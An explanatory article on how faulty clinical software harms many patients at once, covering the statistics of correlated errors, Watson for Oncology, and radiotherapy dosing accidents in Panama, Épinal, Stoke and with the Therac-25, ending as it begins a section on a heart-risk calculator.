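# How clinical algorithms fail: software faults, dosing errors, hacking and harm to many patients at once

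## How one software fault reaches many patients

A clinical algorithm is a set of computed steps whose output guides or carries out a patient's care. Some are short enough to do on paper, such as multiplying a child's weight by a dose per kilogram and capping the result at the adult maximum. Others consist of hundreds of hand-written rules, or of a model fitted to the records of past patients. Hospitals and clinics use them to calculate doses, estimate the risk of a heart attack or an infection, check prescriptions and suggest treatments. Some devices, such as automated insulin pumps, use an algorithm to deliver the drug without waiting for anyone to approve the dose.

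Hundreds of hospitals can run copies of one program, and every copy contains the same mistakes. A clinician who misreads a chart usually harms one patient, while a mistake in shared software affects every patient who fits the conditions that trigger it, until someone finds it. When a single source causes many failures at once, engineers call them common-cause failures.

### Where a person can still step in

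The likely mistakes in a fixed formula are a wrong constant, unit or input, and a pharmacist can check the result with a calculator. A rule set is longer, but people can still read it. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes one that pharmacists built from medication errors recorded between 2011 and 2013. Its first version covered 150 drugs. When a physician submits an order, the ordering system sends it to the rule program, and any warnings appear on the screen for the physician to override or act on by cancelling the order. A learned model is harder to inspect because no single line contains the rule that produced a given answer.

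How much a wrong output matters depends on how it is used. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under a framework the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2019, the significance of medical software depends partly on whether its output informs a clinician's decision, drives it, or itself diagnoses or treats. When software only informs, several people stand between the output and the patient: whoever enters the data, the doctor who signs the order, the pharmacist who fills it and the nurse who gives the drug. An automated pump removes most of them, so the remaining safeguards are an alarm and the patient, who may be asleep.

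Clinicians do use these chances to refuse. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of a program that suggested blood-pressure drugs for people with kidney disease, found that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, usually because they wanted to repeat the measurement, check the chart or talk to the patient first. Even when they accepted an order that the program had already ticked, they signed it only about a third of the time. This is evidence that clinicians think for themselves, but weaker evidence that they would catch a faulty recommendation, because the researchers had not planted any. Hashimoto and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, and consider it most dangerous when the output is plausible but wrong. Clinicians can also override only what appears on the screen, so their ability to refuse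 does not protect patients when the program fails to show a warning.

### Topol's argument, and the case he used

In a 2019 review of medical AI, Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who writes mostly in favour of the technology, argued that a flawed algorithm could injure a vast number of patients, whereas one doctor's mistake hurts one. He called the risk from faulty algorithms "exponentially higher" than the risk in a single meeting of doctor and patient. A hacker could also cause such widespread harm on purpose, he warned, for instance by making insulin pumps overdose their wearers. He said algorithms must therefore be debugged, audited, tested in simulation and validated before routine use.

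Topol's example was Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM sold to hospitals to advise on cancer treatment. STAT, a medical news site, reported the details in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). It had seen portions of two slide decks that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, presented inside the company in mid-2017. IBM had trained the program on "synthetic" patients made up by IBM engineers and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One or two doctors set the recommendations for each type of cancer. In the case that Topol repeated, Watson proposed chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries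 a boxed warning against that use because it can cause fatal haemorrhage.

It is less clear whether any of this hurt anyone. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from IBM's own system testing and never concerned a real patient. STAT found no mention of injured patients in the slides. Fortune (2018) restated this as "no patients were harmed", which the slides cannot establish because nobody had followed up with patients to check. IBM said 230 hospitals used the program, but STAT's account does not say how many patients Watson advised on, or for how many of them its advice was wrong.

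*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea that compared Watson's advice with the decisions of tumour boards, the panels of specialists who decide a patient's treatment together. In 1,473 of 1,807 cases (81.5%), the board chose a treatment that Watson had recommended or listed for consideration. Among the cancers that the paper breaks down by stage, agreement ranged from 94.3% in stage I to III rectal cancer to 41.9% in stage IV gastric cancer, where there were only 43 patients. Among the 1,738 cases with a full breakdown, the board chose a treatment that Watson had marked "not recommended" in 166 (9.55%).

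These rates measure how often the program agreed with the board. They don't show which was wrong when the two differed, and they don't measure patients' outcomes. Norden had also told his colleagues that the design of IBM's own agreement studies made negative findings unlikely. *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) reported that IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets, but not the core Watson technology. The business's disappointing performance is not evidence that patients were injured either.

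So Watson is a poor example of mass harm, though it does show how a mistake gets shared. STAT attributed the problem to Watson's training rather than a coding error. The recommendations reflected the treatment preferences of the doctors who trained it, and in places departed from US national guidelines. A doctor's unusual preference ordinarily affects only that doctor's own patients, but these preferences were built into a product sold around the world. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) adds that a system trained at one hospital may do badly at another, where the patients or the record-keeping differ.

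### The same average, a very different spread

Simple arithmetic can test the numerical part of Topol's claim. Suppose that each of 10,000 patients has a 1% risk of an error, and that the errors are independent, as unrelated slips by different clinicians roughly are. The expected number of errors is 100, and the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 10. Nearly every group of 10,000 patients would have between 70 and 130 errors.

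If the same 10,000 patients instead depend on one program with a 1% chance of containing a fault that affects all of them, the expected number who suffer an error is still 100. But the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 995.

The two arrangements are equally risky for an individual patient, so a person choosing only for herself has no reason to prefer one. A health service does have a reason, because 10,000 wrong treatments at once may be more than it can detect, treat or correct. A program's past record is also a poor guide to its risk. Out of a hundred such programs, ninety-nine would have a spotless record, better than any group of clinicians could show, and users could not tell the hundredth from the others until it failed.

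Most real situations lie between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two patients: 0 if an error in one patient carries no information about the next, 1 if errors come all together or not at all. For n patients who each have an error risk p, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of errors is

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Each patient contributes p(1 − p) to the total. Every ordered pair of patients then contributes a further r × p(1 − p), and there are n(n − 1) such pairs, close to 100 million for 10,000 patients. With so many pairs, even a faint correlation has a large effect:

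| Correlation r between errors | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A fault that affects every patient is an extreme case. A more ordinary one might have a one-in-five chance of being in the software and affect only the 5% of patients who take a certain drug. The average is again 100 errors, but the actual number is either zero or about 500. The correlation between patients' errors is about 0.04, and the standard deviation is about 200 errors.

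"Exponentially higher" is therefore wrong if taken literally. The average is np, which does not depend on r, so correlation alone does not raise it. Correlation does increase the spread, which grows in proportion to the number of patients when errors are fully shared, but only with the square root of that number when errors are independent. For 10,000 patients, this makes the spread at most 100 times wider. That is a large increase but not an exponential one, which would require each additional patient to multiply the risk by a fixed factor. Topol's comparison does hold for the worst case, because a single faulty program can harm everyone who depends on it, while a single bad consultation can harm only one person.

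### Estimating the harm from a fault

Once a fault exists, a rougher calculation is more useful than the variance:

people harmed = patients per day × days until found × share who meet the trigger × chance of harm once triggered

A hypothetical program that handles 200 new patients a day, with a fault that goes unnoticed for 90 days, would expose 18,000 people. If 5% of them meet the conditions that trigger the fault, 900 get a wrong output. If each wrong output has a 2% chance of causing injury, about 18 people are injured. All three figures correctly describe the same event, but treating the number exposed as the number injured would overstate the harm by a factor of a thousand.

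Patients remain exposed after a fault is found, until the manufacturer writes a correction and the hospitals install it. When the dates of discovery and correction differ, the second term is therefore better measured as the exposure window from the fault's first use on patients to its correction. The last term covers whether a pharmacist or nurse catches the wrong output, how wrong it is, and how much error the patient's body can tolerate. A large overdose of insulin acts within hours, while a heart-risk score that is too low may lead to harm years later because the patient never received a needed drug.

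The four terms also depend on one another. A program that multiplies doses by ten will injure people quickly, so someone will probably stop it quickly. A program that adds a few per cent to doses may injure only a small share of patients, but over a long period it could injure more people in total. Faults that are rarely triggered also tend to last, because no single clinic sees enough cases to notice a pattern.

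### Why a systematic error can go unnoticed

People spot mistakes largely by contrast. If one dose in a list is double the others, a pharmacist will ask about it. But if a program makes every dose 7% too high, each dose looks right beside the one before it, this month's average matches last month's, and new staff learn the inflated doses as normal. This is miscalibration, a systematic gap between the output and the true value, and comparing outputs with each other will not reveal it. Someone has to check them against an outside reference, such as a physical measurement, a hand calculation from first principles, a second program written by a different team, or the results of patients treated elsewhere.

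Topol observed in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026) that doctors like to call their field precise, and that a person who repeats the same mistake is, "in a perverse way, very precise". Consistency is easy to check and reassuring, but consistent results can be wrong every time.

Missing outputs are harder still to notice, because clinicians complain about needless alerts but see nothing on the screen when an alert fails to appear. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, collected from several health-care organisations, in programs that warn or remind clinicians about drugs. All nine involved the setting for how a drug enters the body, such as by mouth, by injection or as eye drops. Some produced alerts that should not have fired, and others suppressed alerts that should have. A common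 cause was a list that included routes by which a drug does not reach the bloodstream in any meaningful amount. With such a list, a rule that checks for dangerous combinations may trigger an alert about a harmless eye drop, and a rule that reminds clinicians to prescribe a medicine may count the eye drop as treatment and suppress the reminder.

Learned models pose an added difficulty because their faults may have no trigger that anyone can describe. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the mistakes of AI systems, and of large language models in particular, can come with high confidence and follow less regular patterns than human mistakes. They advise hospitals to examine the type of error a system makes as well as the rate. If two programs are each wrong 1% of the time, one that concentrates its errors in patients with kidney failure poses a very different risk from one that scatters them.

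### What shared software has in its favour

The arithmetic above assumed that software and clinicians have the same 1% error rate, but software will often make fewer errors. Topol cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that serious diagnostic errors leave nearly 800,000 Americans a year dead or permanently disabled. He also cites trials in which software helped. In a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women who had mammograms, radiologists with AI support found approximately 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. At fifteen clinics in Nairobi, over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who used an AI consultation tool made fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment. In both cases a clinician stayed in charge, and the outcomes were detections and errors, not survival. Still, wide use multiplies the benefit of a tool that lowers the error rate, just as it multiplies the harm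 from a fault.

Suppose that shared software halves the risk in the earlier example, from 1% to 0.5%. The average falls from 100 errors to 50, but if the software still fails for either every patient or none, the standard deviation is about 705. Whether the lower average justifies the risk of harming everyone at once depends on how much worse one disaster is than the same number of injuries spread over many years, which statistics cannot settle. A health service can also limit how many patients one fault harms by using several independently written programs. With ten programs, each serving 1,000 patients and each with a 1% chance of failing all of them, the average is 100 errors, as in the earlier example, but the standard deviation is about 315 instead of 995. However, the service must then test and maintain ten programs, and each has fewer users who might notice a fault.

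Another advantage of software is that it is easier to correct. Changing a bad habit shared by a thousand doctors requires reaching each of them, and some will not listen. A manufacturer can correct a program once and send the new version everywhere, though a bad correction spreads just as fast. If a hospital has kept the inputs, its staff can run them through the corrected program and list every patient whose result changes. The hospital can then count the people who received a wrong output instead of guessing, and doctors know whom to call back. There is no comparable way to find the patients affected by a clinician who has misjudged something for ten years and written down only her conclusions.

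Clinicians' errors are not independent either. Doctors train in the same schools and follow the same guidelines, and a wrong guideline can mislead doctors across a whole country, which is further than most software reaches. A correlation of only 0.01 between their errors would raise the standard deviation in the example from 10 to 100. But doctors vary in how closely they follow a guideline. Medicine usually treats this variation as a defect, yet it protects some patients from a bad guideline, whereas a program applies its rule every time. Clinicians' errors are therefore less correlated than software errors, but the gap is probably narrower than Topol's single doctor with a single patient suggests.

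### What recalls and injury reports count

Much of the public evidence on faulty medical software comes from recalls and injury reports, and people easily misread both. The US FDA sorts recalls into three classes, defined in its *Recalls Background and Definitions*. In Class I, there is a reasonable probability that using the product will cause serious harm to health or death. In Class II, the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote. In Class III, the product is unlikely to cause harm.

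All three definitions concern the harm a product could cause, so a Class I recall may follow several deaths or none. A recall does not always require returning the product. For medical devices, it can be a "correction", which includes repairing, modifying, adjusting or relabelling the device without physically removing it to another place. A software update can be a correction, and the patient may keep wearing the device throughout. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, and the FDA states that it has rarely needed to require one for a device. When the FDA learns of a company's action, it reviews the plan, assesses the hazard and assigns the class, so the classification can come some time after the repair has begun.

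Reports of injury have a different weakness, which is that they count only what people chose to report. *Analysis of Patient Safety Incidents in Primary Care* examined 1,129 incidents that staff at 24 health centres in the Tarragona region of Spain reported through a voluntary electronic system during 2018. A quarter never reached the patient, 66.5% reached the patient without causing harm, and 8.5% (96 incidents) were adverse events. Nurses filed almost half of the reports, but doctors filed 70.8% of those about adverse events. If more nurses or fewer doctors had taken part, the share of adverse events would have been lower with no change in the care, so the 8.5% is not the chance that an error injures someone.

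Such totals also lack a denominator. *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* cites 889 medication-error reports from Pennsylvania in the first half of 2016 that named health IT as a factor, but also credits health IT with reducing medication errors. Both can be true, because 889 reports could come from a dangerous system with few users or a safe one that handles millions of orders. Common-cause faults distort the count further. While a fault is hidden, patients and doctors blame the illness and file few reports. Once a recall makes the news, people report old injuries all at once, including some the fault did not cause, so the number of reports can jump in the same month the company corrects the fault.

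## Radiotherapy planning software that miscalculated doses: Panama and Épinal

Radiotherapy destroys tumours with radiation, but only a narrow range of doses works, because too little lets the cancer return and too much destroys the healthy tissue around it. An oncologist prescribes the dose in grays (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation, and usually splits it into daily sessions of about 2 Gy over several weeks. The operator of a machine with a cobalt source can't set the dose at the tumour directly, only how long the beam stays on. Planning software calculates that time from the prescribed dose. It takes the machine's measured output in grays per minute, corrects it for the width of the beam, the depth of the tumour and anything in the beam's path, and divides the prescribed dose by the result. If the software underestimates how much radiation reaches the tumour, the treatment lasts too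 long.

### Panama: several blocks traced as one

In 2000 the National Oncology Institute in Panama City was treating 70 to 80 patients a day on a single cobalt machine. *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) is the fullest account of what went wrong there. It was written by doctors and physicists whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sent at the government's request.

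The trouble began with shielding blocks, which sit in the beam to protect healthy tissue. For each block, a physicist traced the outline on an electronic tablet and entered the share of radiation that passes through it, 5% in these cases. The planning program, made by Multidata Systems in St Louis, accepted at most four blocks per beam when calculating a map of the dose. One oncologist wanted a fifth to protect surgical scar tissue. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation. They knew this made the dose a few per cent too low, but accepted it because they had no better method.

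In August 2000, they found that the program accepted several blocks as if they were one. They traced a loop around the inner edges of all the blocks, continued into a second loop around the outer edges, and entered the 5% once. The method was also quicker, so they began using it for patients with only four blocks.

If the second loop was traced in the opposite direction to the first, the software calculated roughly the right treatment time, but if both were traced in the same direction, it calculated about twice the correct time. Nobody had written the procedure down, so the direction of tracing varied between plans.

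The IAEA team reproduced the fault and then tested it under different conditions. With both loops in the same direction, the program greatly overestimated how quickly the beam weakened in the body. At a depth of ten centimetres it calculated half the correct dose, so it doubled the treatment time to compensate. The same error occurred with a single small block in one corner, which should barely affect the middle of the beam. The error depended on the transmission figure and hardly at all on the size and shape of the blocks. Consultants from the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston suspected that the program was leaving out scattered radiation. This would be consistent with the error, since much of the dose deep in the body comes from rays scattered by the surrounding tissue, but it remained unconfirmed.

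The program gave no warning, and it printed a diagram with every block in its proper place, which seemed to confirm that the entry was good. The dose map did change. Cari Borrás, the medical physicist who led the Pan American Health Organization's calculations for Panama, argues in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006) that the curves did not resemble the normal ones for such a treatment, and that the physicists would have found the problem sooner if they had noticed. The IAEA team thought the difference was not so obvious once the program had combined several beams, as it did for all these patients.

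### One treatment time, worked by hand

The team recalculated every patient's dose by hand. For patient 6, a middle-aged woman with cervical cancer, the beam from the front stayed on for 1.22 minutes a day. At the point where her four beams crossed, it delivered

1.22 min × 1.85 Gy/min × 1.05 × 0.54 × 0.982 = 1.26 Gy

Here 1.85 Gy per minute is the machine's output just below the skin, 1.05 corrects for the width of the beam, 0.54 is the share of the dose that remains at a depth of 11 cm, and 0.982 is the share that gets through the tray holding the blocks. The beam from the back added 1.32 Gy and the two side beams added 0.55 and 0.54 Gy. The total was 3.67 Gy a day, or about 92 Gy over 25 sessions.

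According to Borrás, the institute's oncologists prescribed 1.8 to 2 Gy a day, and around 50 Gy in total from the external beams for cancers like this one. The front beam should have been on for 0.60 to 0.67 minutes to deliver that daily dose with the beams in the same proportions.

Even 92 Gy understates the damage, because healthy tissue repairs itself less well after a few large doses than after many small ones. Radiotherapists therefore convert an unusual course into the dose that would do the same harm in ordinary 2 Gy sessions:

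equivalent dose = total dose × (daily dose + 3) ÷ (2 + 3)

The 3 is a constant for late damage to the intestine. For patient 6 the equivalent dose comes to 122 Gy. The IAEA lists 80 Gy as a dose at which 25 to 50% of patients develop ulcers or narrowing of the rectum within five years.

This calculation requires a calculator, the patient's records and a table of published values, and doing it before the first session would have exposed the fault. The institute's physicists checked each other's work, and two of them signed every chart, but they checked only whether the times in the chart matched the printout. In March 2001, Borrás and her colleagues used a copy of a dead patient's chart to calculate that the patient had received 94 Gy instead of the prescribed 40 Gy.

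### Four months from the first symptoms to the cause

In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had diarrhoea for unusually long, and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists found nothing wrong in the charts, because the charts reproduced the wrong times. More patients fell ill in December. The physicists began a new search in February and found the error in March. A measurement in a tank of water, which stands in for the body, confirmed it.

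The delay mattered because 15 of the 28 overdosed patients began treatment in November or later, according to the IAEA team's patient records. These 15 include all five patients whose deaths the team linked to radiation. One of the five started on 29 November and the other four in January.

An outside audit in February 2001 also missed the fault. The auditors planned a treatment with one shielding block, delivered it to a water tank and measured a dose within about 2% of the prescription. They did not know that the physicists now entered several blocks together, a practice not recorded in any written procedure. The technicians who ran the machine could have noticed that some patients lay under the beam about twice as long as others with similar cancers. But the evening shift often had no oncologist, and patients went to a different hospital for check-ups, usually with a doctor who had not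 prescribed their treatment.

### What happened to the 28 patients

By the time the IAEA team arrived in late May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died. The team concluded that radiation had caused three of the deaths and had probably caused two more. It thought another patient had most likely died of cancer, which had spread, and it had too little information to judge the other two deaths. Pathologists had done an autopsy on only one of the eight, a man with a perforated bowel. For the rest, the doctors relied on medical charts, symptoms and timing. One of the three deaths attributed to radiation is recorded as "assumed to be radiation related".

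More patients died as slower damage appeared. Borrás found that 23 of the 28 had died by August 2005, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation. The five survivors were still under the institute's care, and one had needed a colostomy.

The institute treated 478 people with radiotherapy between August 2000 and early March 2001. Borrás found that physicists had traced the blocks as a single outline for 56 of these patients. For 28 of the 56, they had traced both loops in the same direction, and these patients received on average 65% more than the prescribed dose. For the other 28, the loops ran in opposite directions. The IAEA team had called the treatment times calculated this way essentially correct, but Borrás calculated an average overdose of 6%. Only 11 of the 56 patients received a dose within the customary tolerance of 5% above or below the prescribed dose.

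One man with prostate cancer developed bowel trouble after six sessions and moved to a private centre, where the error was repeated. The physicist there, who also worked at the institute, took the institute's incorrect treatment time and adjusted it for the strength of the centre's own cobalt source. The man should have received 65 Gy but got 93 Gy, an overdose of 43%. The IAEA team, which did not have the centre's records, had estimated the overdose at about 20%.

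### Épinal: several faults in one department

The hospital at Épinal, in eastern France, had at least five separate faults between 1987 and 2006. Michel Bourguignon (2009), then a commissioner of ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, describes each one in *Radiothérapie*. He reports that the department treated 600 to 700 patients a year with two oncologists and one physicist, who worked four-fifths time.

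The most severe overdoses were discovered first. In May 2004 the department changed its treatment for prostate cancer, which used wedges to make a beam stronger on one side than on the other. A wedge can be a fixed piece of metal, or the machine can imitate one by moving a shutter while the beam is on. The two methods need different amounts of radiation, and for some patients the planning software was set for a different method from the one the machine used. Of the 99 men who had the new treatment, 24 received 20 to 30% too much radiation, according to a history that ASN published in 2023. Ten of them died of the complications.

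Symptoms appeared in January 2005, but the men's doctors and radiotherapists played them down until a gastroenterologist in Nancy raised the alarm. The department stopped using the software in August and told the regional authorities in September. The national authorities did not hear of the problem until July 2006.

Patients treated at other times then reported the same symptoms, which led investigators to a second fault, this one not a software miscalculation. Since October 2000, staff had taken daily X-ray images with the treatment machine to check each patient's position. The images added to the dose, and nobody had reduced the treatment dose to compensate. The overdose was 8 to 10%. Bourguignon counts 411 affected patients and ASN counts 409. ASN reports that 66 of the 409 had severe complications. Two of the 409 died as a result of the overdose.

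The third and oldest fault dated from 1987, when the department began to calibrate the dose at the centre of the tumour instead of at the skin. The hospital changed the formula in a program it had written itself, but left out a correction for distance. Radiation spreads as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance from the source. The program therefore made treatments slightly too long, by an amount that depended on the machine. Bourguignon gives an overdose of 3% for 1,100 patients, 5.5% for 3,600 and 7.1% for 312.

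Those percentages suggest what the missing term was. A beam delivers its maximum dose at a certain depth d below the skin, and more energetic beams reach it deeper. If the source is 100 cm away, forgetting to allow for the extra distance d gives an error of

((100 + d) ÷ 100)² − 1

For depths of 1.5, 2.7 and 3.5 cm, this comes to 3.0%, 5.5% and 7.1%. These depths are realistic for the three beams, which Bourguignon gives as 6, 12 and 25 megavolts. He does not give the distances, so this is a reconstruction, but the match is close.

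The program was corrected in July 2000. Investigators learned of the fault only in July 2007, after finding a patient's file in which the dose per session changed partway through treatment for no apparent reason. ASN dates the fault from 1989 and reports that 5,000 patients were treated in the period, about 300 of whom received an excess dose above 7%. Bourguignon dates it from 1987 and counts about 5,000 people overdosed, plus 2,700 treated correctly.

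The two remaining faults affected women with breast cancer. In 1993, eight women received 60 to 84 Gy instead of 50 because the calculation for wedges on a new machine was wrong. In 1999, an unsuitable technique exposed the hearts of 36 women to too much radiation, and nine of them developed serious heart complications.

### Large errors and small ones

| Fault | Overdose | Patients | Time in use | How it came to light |
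|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama, blocks traced as one | 65% on average | 28 | 7 months | Severe diarrhoea |
| Épinal, mismatched wedge settings | 20–30% | 24 | 15 months | Bowel complications |
| Épinal, uncounted imaging dose | 8–10% | 409 or 411 | 6 years | Patients came forward |
| Épinal, in-house program | 3–7% | About 5,000 | 11 or 13 years | An unexplained change in an old file |

Larger errors led sooner to injuries that doctors could not explain. Correct radiotherapy also injures some patients. The IAEA puts the accepted complication rate at about 5%, so a slight rise is hard to distinguish from chance. Borrás cites guidance from the International Commission on Radiological Protection that a well-trained clinician should be able to detect an overdose of 10% or more from an unusual number of bad reactions. The overdoses from the in-house program at Épinal never reached 10%, and the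 3% overdose given to 1,100 patients was within the 5% tolerance that Borrás applied in Panama.

Small overdoses given to many patients are also much less dangerous than their total suggests. Added up across all patients, the overdoses from Épinal's in-house program equalled about 250 full courses of treatment, compared with about 18 in Panama. Yet ASN attributes two deaths to the program, while Panama had at least 18. Damage to the bowel rises steeply once the dose passes what the tissue can tolerate, so an excess concentrated in a few patients kills far more people than the same excess spread over thousands. It is also harder to be sure that the overdoses caused the two deaths at Épinal, because someone who received 7% too much might have had the same complication at the correct dose.

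Even a large overdose can go unnoticed. The imaging overdoses at Épinal were close to the 10% threshold and caused dozens of severe complications, but Bourguignon reports that the department was not following up those patients. Mass overdoses can also happen without a computer. In Costa Rica in 1996, a physicist calibrating a cobalt machine mistook decimal fractions of a minute for seconds, and the hospital overdosed 114 patients in about a month.

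### Underdosing in Britain

An underdose is even harder to notice than an overdose. Between 1982 and 1990 the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent gave 1,045 patients too little radiation because staff kept making a correction by hand that the planning software already made. If a correction should shorten a treatment by 10%, making it twice gives the patient 10% less than the prescribed dose. Borrás attributes the error to incomplete understanding and testing of the software. She reports that the cancer came back locally in 492 of the patients, a figure she took from a law firm's website. Some of those cancers would have returned even after the correct dose. Eighty of the 1,045 patients sued the health authority and won a total of £2 million.

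An underdose is harder to notice than an overdose because it causes no unexpected burns or diarrhoea. The only sign is that the cancer returns, which doctors attribute to the disease. Borrás complains that radiation regulators investigate only overdoses. In Panama, doctors followed up patients who had not been overdosed and found more recurrences of cervical cancer than expected, possibly because of long gaps between the stages of treatment.

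### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is the best-known case of faulty medical software, but its fault lay in the software that controlled the beam rather than in planning software. The machine could treat with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons, the software could fail to register part of the change and fire the strong beam with no target in its path. An earlier model had a similar software flaw, but separate electrical safety circuits kept it from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to six known patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died. The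 trigger was rare, so most patients got correct treatment and the manufacturer at first refused to believe the machine could be at fault.

### User error or software error?

Official accounts of the Panama accident differ on responsibility. The IAEA team declined to assign it and described a combination of human and technical causes. The team criticised the manual for not explaining how to trace a block, which left users to work it out from remarks in separate sections. According to one of those remarks, the direction of tracing made no difference. Borrás reads the manual as requiring users to trace one block at a time, and calls the shortcut a violation of the instructions. She adds that a good program would have alerted the user.

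According to Borrás, the FDA found that the manufacturer, Multidata, had received at least six complaints about miscalculations with certain blocks, had not identified the root cause in its code, and was still selling a version that could make the same error. In 2003 the FDA obtained an injunction that stopped the company from making and distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States.

Panamanian prosecutors charged three of the institute's physicists and sought convictions for second-degree murder. In November 2004 a court acquitted one and convicted the other two, sentencing each to four years in prison and a seven-year ban from the profession. Both appealed. Prosecutors did not charge the institute or the oncologists. Courts in Missouri and Panama dismissed the patients' cases against Multidata without deciding whether the software was to blame.

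The strongest evidence against the software is that it calculated treatment times that differed by a factor of two for the same blocks, depending on how they were entered, and users couldn't tell from the screen which time to trust. The strongest evidence against the physicists is that they used an untested method on patients, although the manual's disclaimer told them to verify results independently. Correcting either failing would have prevented the overdoses, so "user error" and "software error" are each only a partial explanation. Sentencing the physicists to prison seems hard to reconcile with the FDA's findings about the manufacturer.

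The causes of the other cases are clearer. In Stoke, the fault lay in the procedure for using the software, which itself worked correctly. With the Therac-25, the software and the missing safety circuits were at fault, not the operators, because correcting a typing mistake is a normal part of using a machine. ASN blames the errors in Épinal's prostate treatments on incorrect use of the planning software. Bourguignon traces them further back, to a new technique that the department introduced without written procedures or enough training. He also wants the software to be in French, especially for the technicians. The imaging overdoses resulted from a faulty procedure.

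Épinal's in-house program is unusual because the hospital was both its manufacturer and its user. ASN describes the fault as wrong parameter settings, while Bourguignon describes it as an error in writing the program. He concludes that such programs are potentially dangerous even when used by the people who wrote them.

Regulators had already seen errors that involved both users and software design. *Treatment Planning System Errors Result in Deaths of Overseas Radiation Therapy Patients* (2001), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviews American reports since 1990. Data entry caused most of the errors that involved planning systems or computer-driven devices, but some had more to do with software design. Some programs filled in a value the user had omitted, such as the correction for a wedge, without warning. Others required millimeters after users had grown used to centimeters.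 In one, pressing Enter twice doubled the distance between the steps of the treatment. That last error was a user's mistake, but calling it one would not prevent other users from repeating it.

### Independent checks, and how one failed

After the accident in Panama, the IAEA alerted governments around the world and urged hospitals to recalculate each patient's dose by hand before the first treatment. For plans too complicated for that, it recommended delivering the treatment to a water tank and measuring the dose. The FDA made Multidata warn all its users, and the IAEA later published guidance on how to test planning software and how often. The Panamanian institute set up a radiation safety and quality committee that meets every week, and increased its staff of physicists to five.

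Recalculating with the same software, even at another hospital, would have given the same wrong treatment time. A hand calculation is also limited, because it normally checks the dose at one point rather than across the whole dose map. Checks also need to cover what staff actually do. Besides the audit of February 2001, the Panamanian institute had taken part since 1987 in a programme in which it irradiated small detectors and posted them to the IAEA. In August 2000, the month the shortcut began, the result was within tolerance because the test measured the machine's output, which was correct.

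Comparing machines across hospitals can catch an error that one hospital's own checks miss because they all share it. A hospital in Toulouse overdosed 145 patients between April 2006 and April 2007 because staff had calibrated a very narrow beam with a detector too large for it. Bourguignon reports that the manufacturer raised the alarm after noticing that the machine's settings differed from those of other machines in the same family.

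In France, ASN refocused its inspections on radiotherapy safety from 2007. That year it wrote to hospitals about imaging doses and beam calibration, and worked with the French Society for Radiation Oncology to draw up a severity scale for accidents. After the prostate overdoses, Bourguignon advised checking the dose independently and measuring it on the patient during treatment.

The second measure, *in vivo* dosimetry, uses a small detector in the path of the beam. Staff convert its reading into a dose and compare it with the planned dose. They can do this without knowing how the software works, so the check can catch faults that nobody anticipated. The IAEA recommended it as an additional safeguard but acknowledged that some countries would struggle to provide the equipment and training.

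Épinal had such detectors from 1995. Their readings disagreed with the doses from the in-house program, and staff concluded that they had set up the detectors wrongly. They applied a systematic correction that brought the readings roughly into line with the program, and the overdoses continued for another five years. Staff could not tell from the disagreement alone whether the detectors or the program was wrong, but a hand calculation, or a measurement in water like the one that confirmed the fault in Panama, could have settled the question.

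## Wrong codes in patient records: a British heart-risk calculator and US veterans' drug checks

Radiotherapy staff typed in many of the inputs by hand, but many other clinical algorithms take their inputs directly from the patient's record, where doctors store diagnoses, drugs and test results as short codes. Computer systems often use different codes for the same disease, so programmers write a table that translates one set into the other, which is called code mapping. A mistake in the table can make a correct formula give a wrong answer.

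Suppose a record system uses the code K40 for rheumatoid arthritis, while a heart-risk calculator expects R7 (both codes are invented). The table needs a row that turns K40 into R7, and it can go wrong in two ways:

| Row in the table | What the calculator receives | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| K40 (rheumatoid arthritis) → R7 | Rheumatoid arthritis | Correct |
| No row for K40 | Nothing, so it assumes the patient doesn't have the disease | Too low |
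| K41 (osteoarthritis) → R7 | Rheumatoid arthritis, which the patient doesn't have | Too high |

One disease can have dozens of codes for its subtypes and complications, and each needs its own row. If one row is missing, only patients whose doctor chose that code get a wrong score. Other patients with the same disease get the right score, so spot checks can easily miss the fault.

### The QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne

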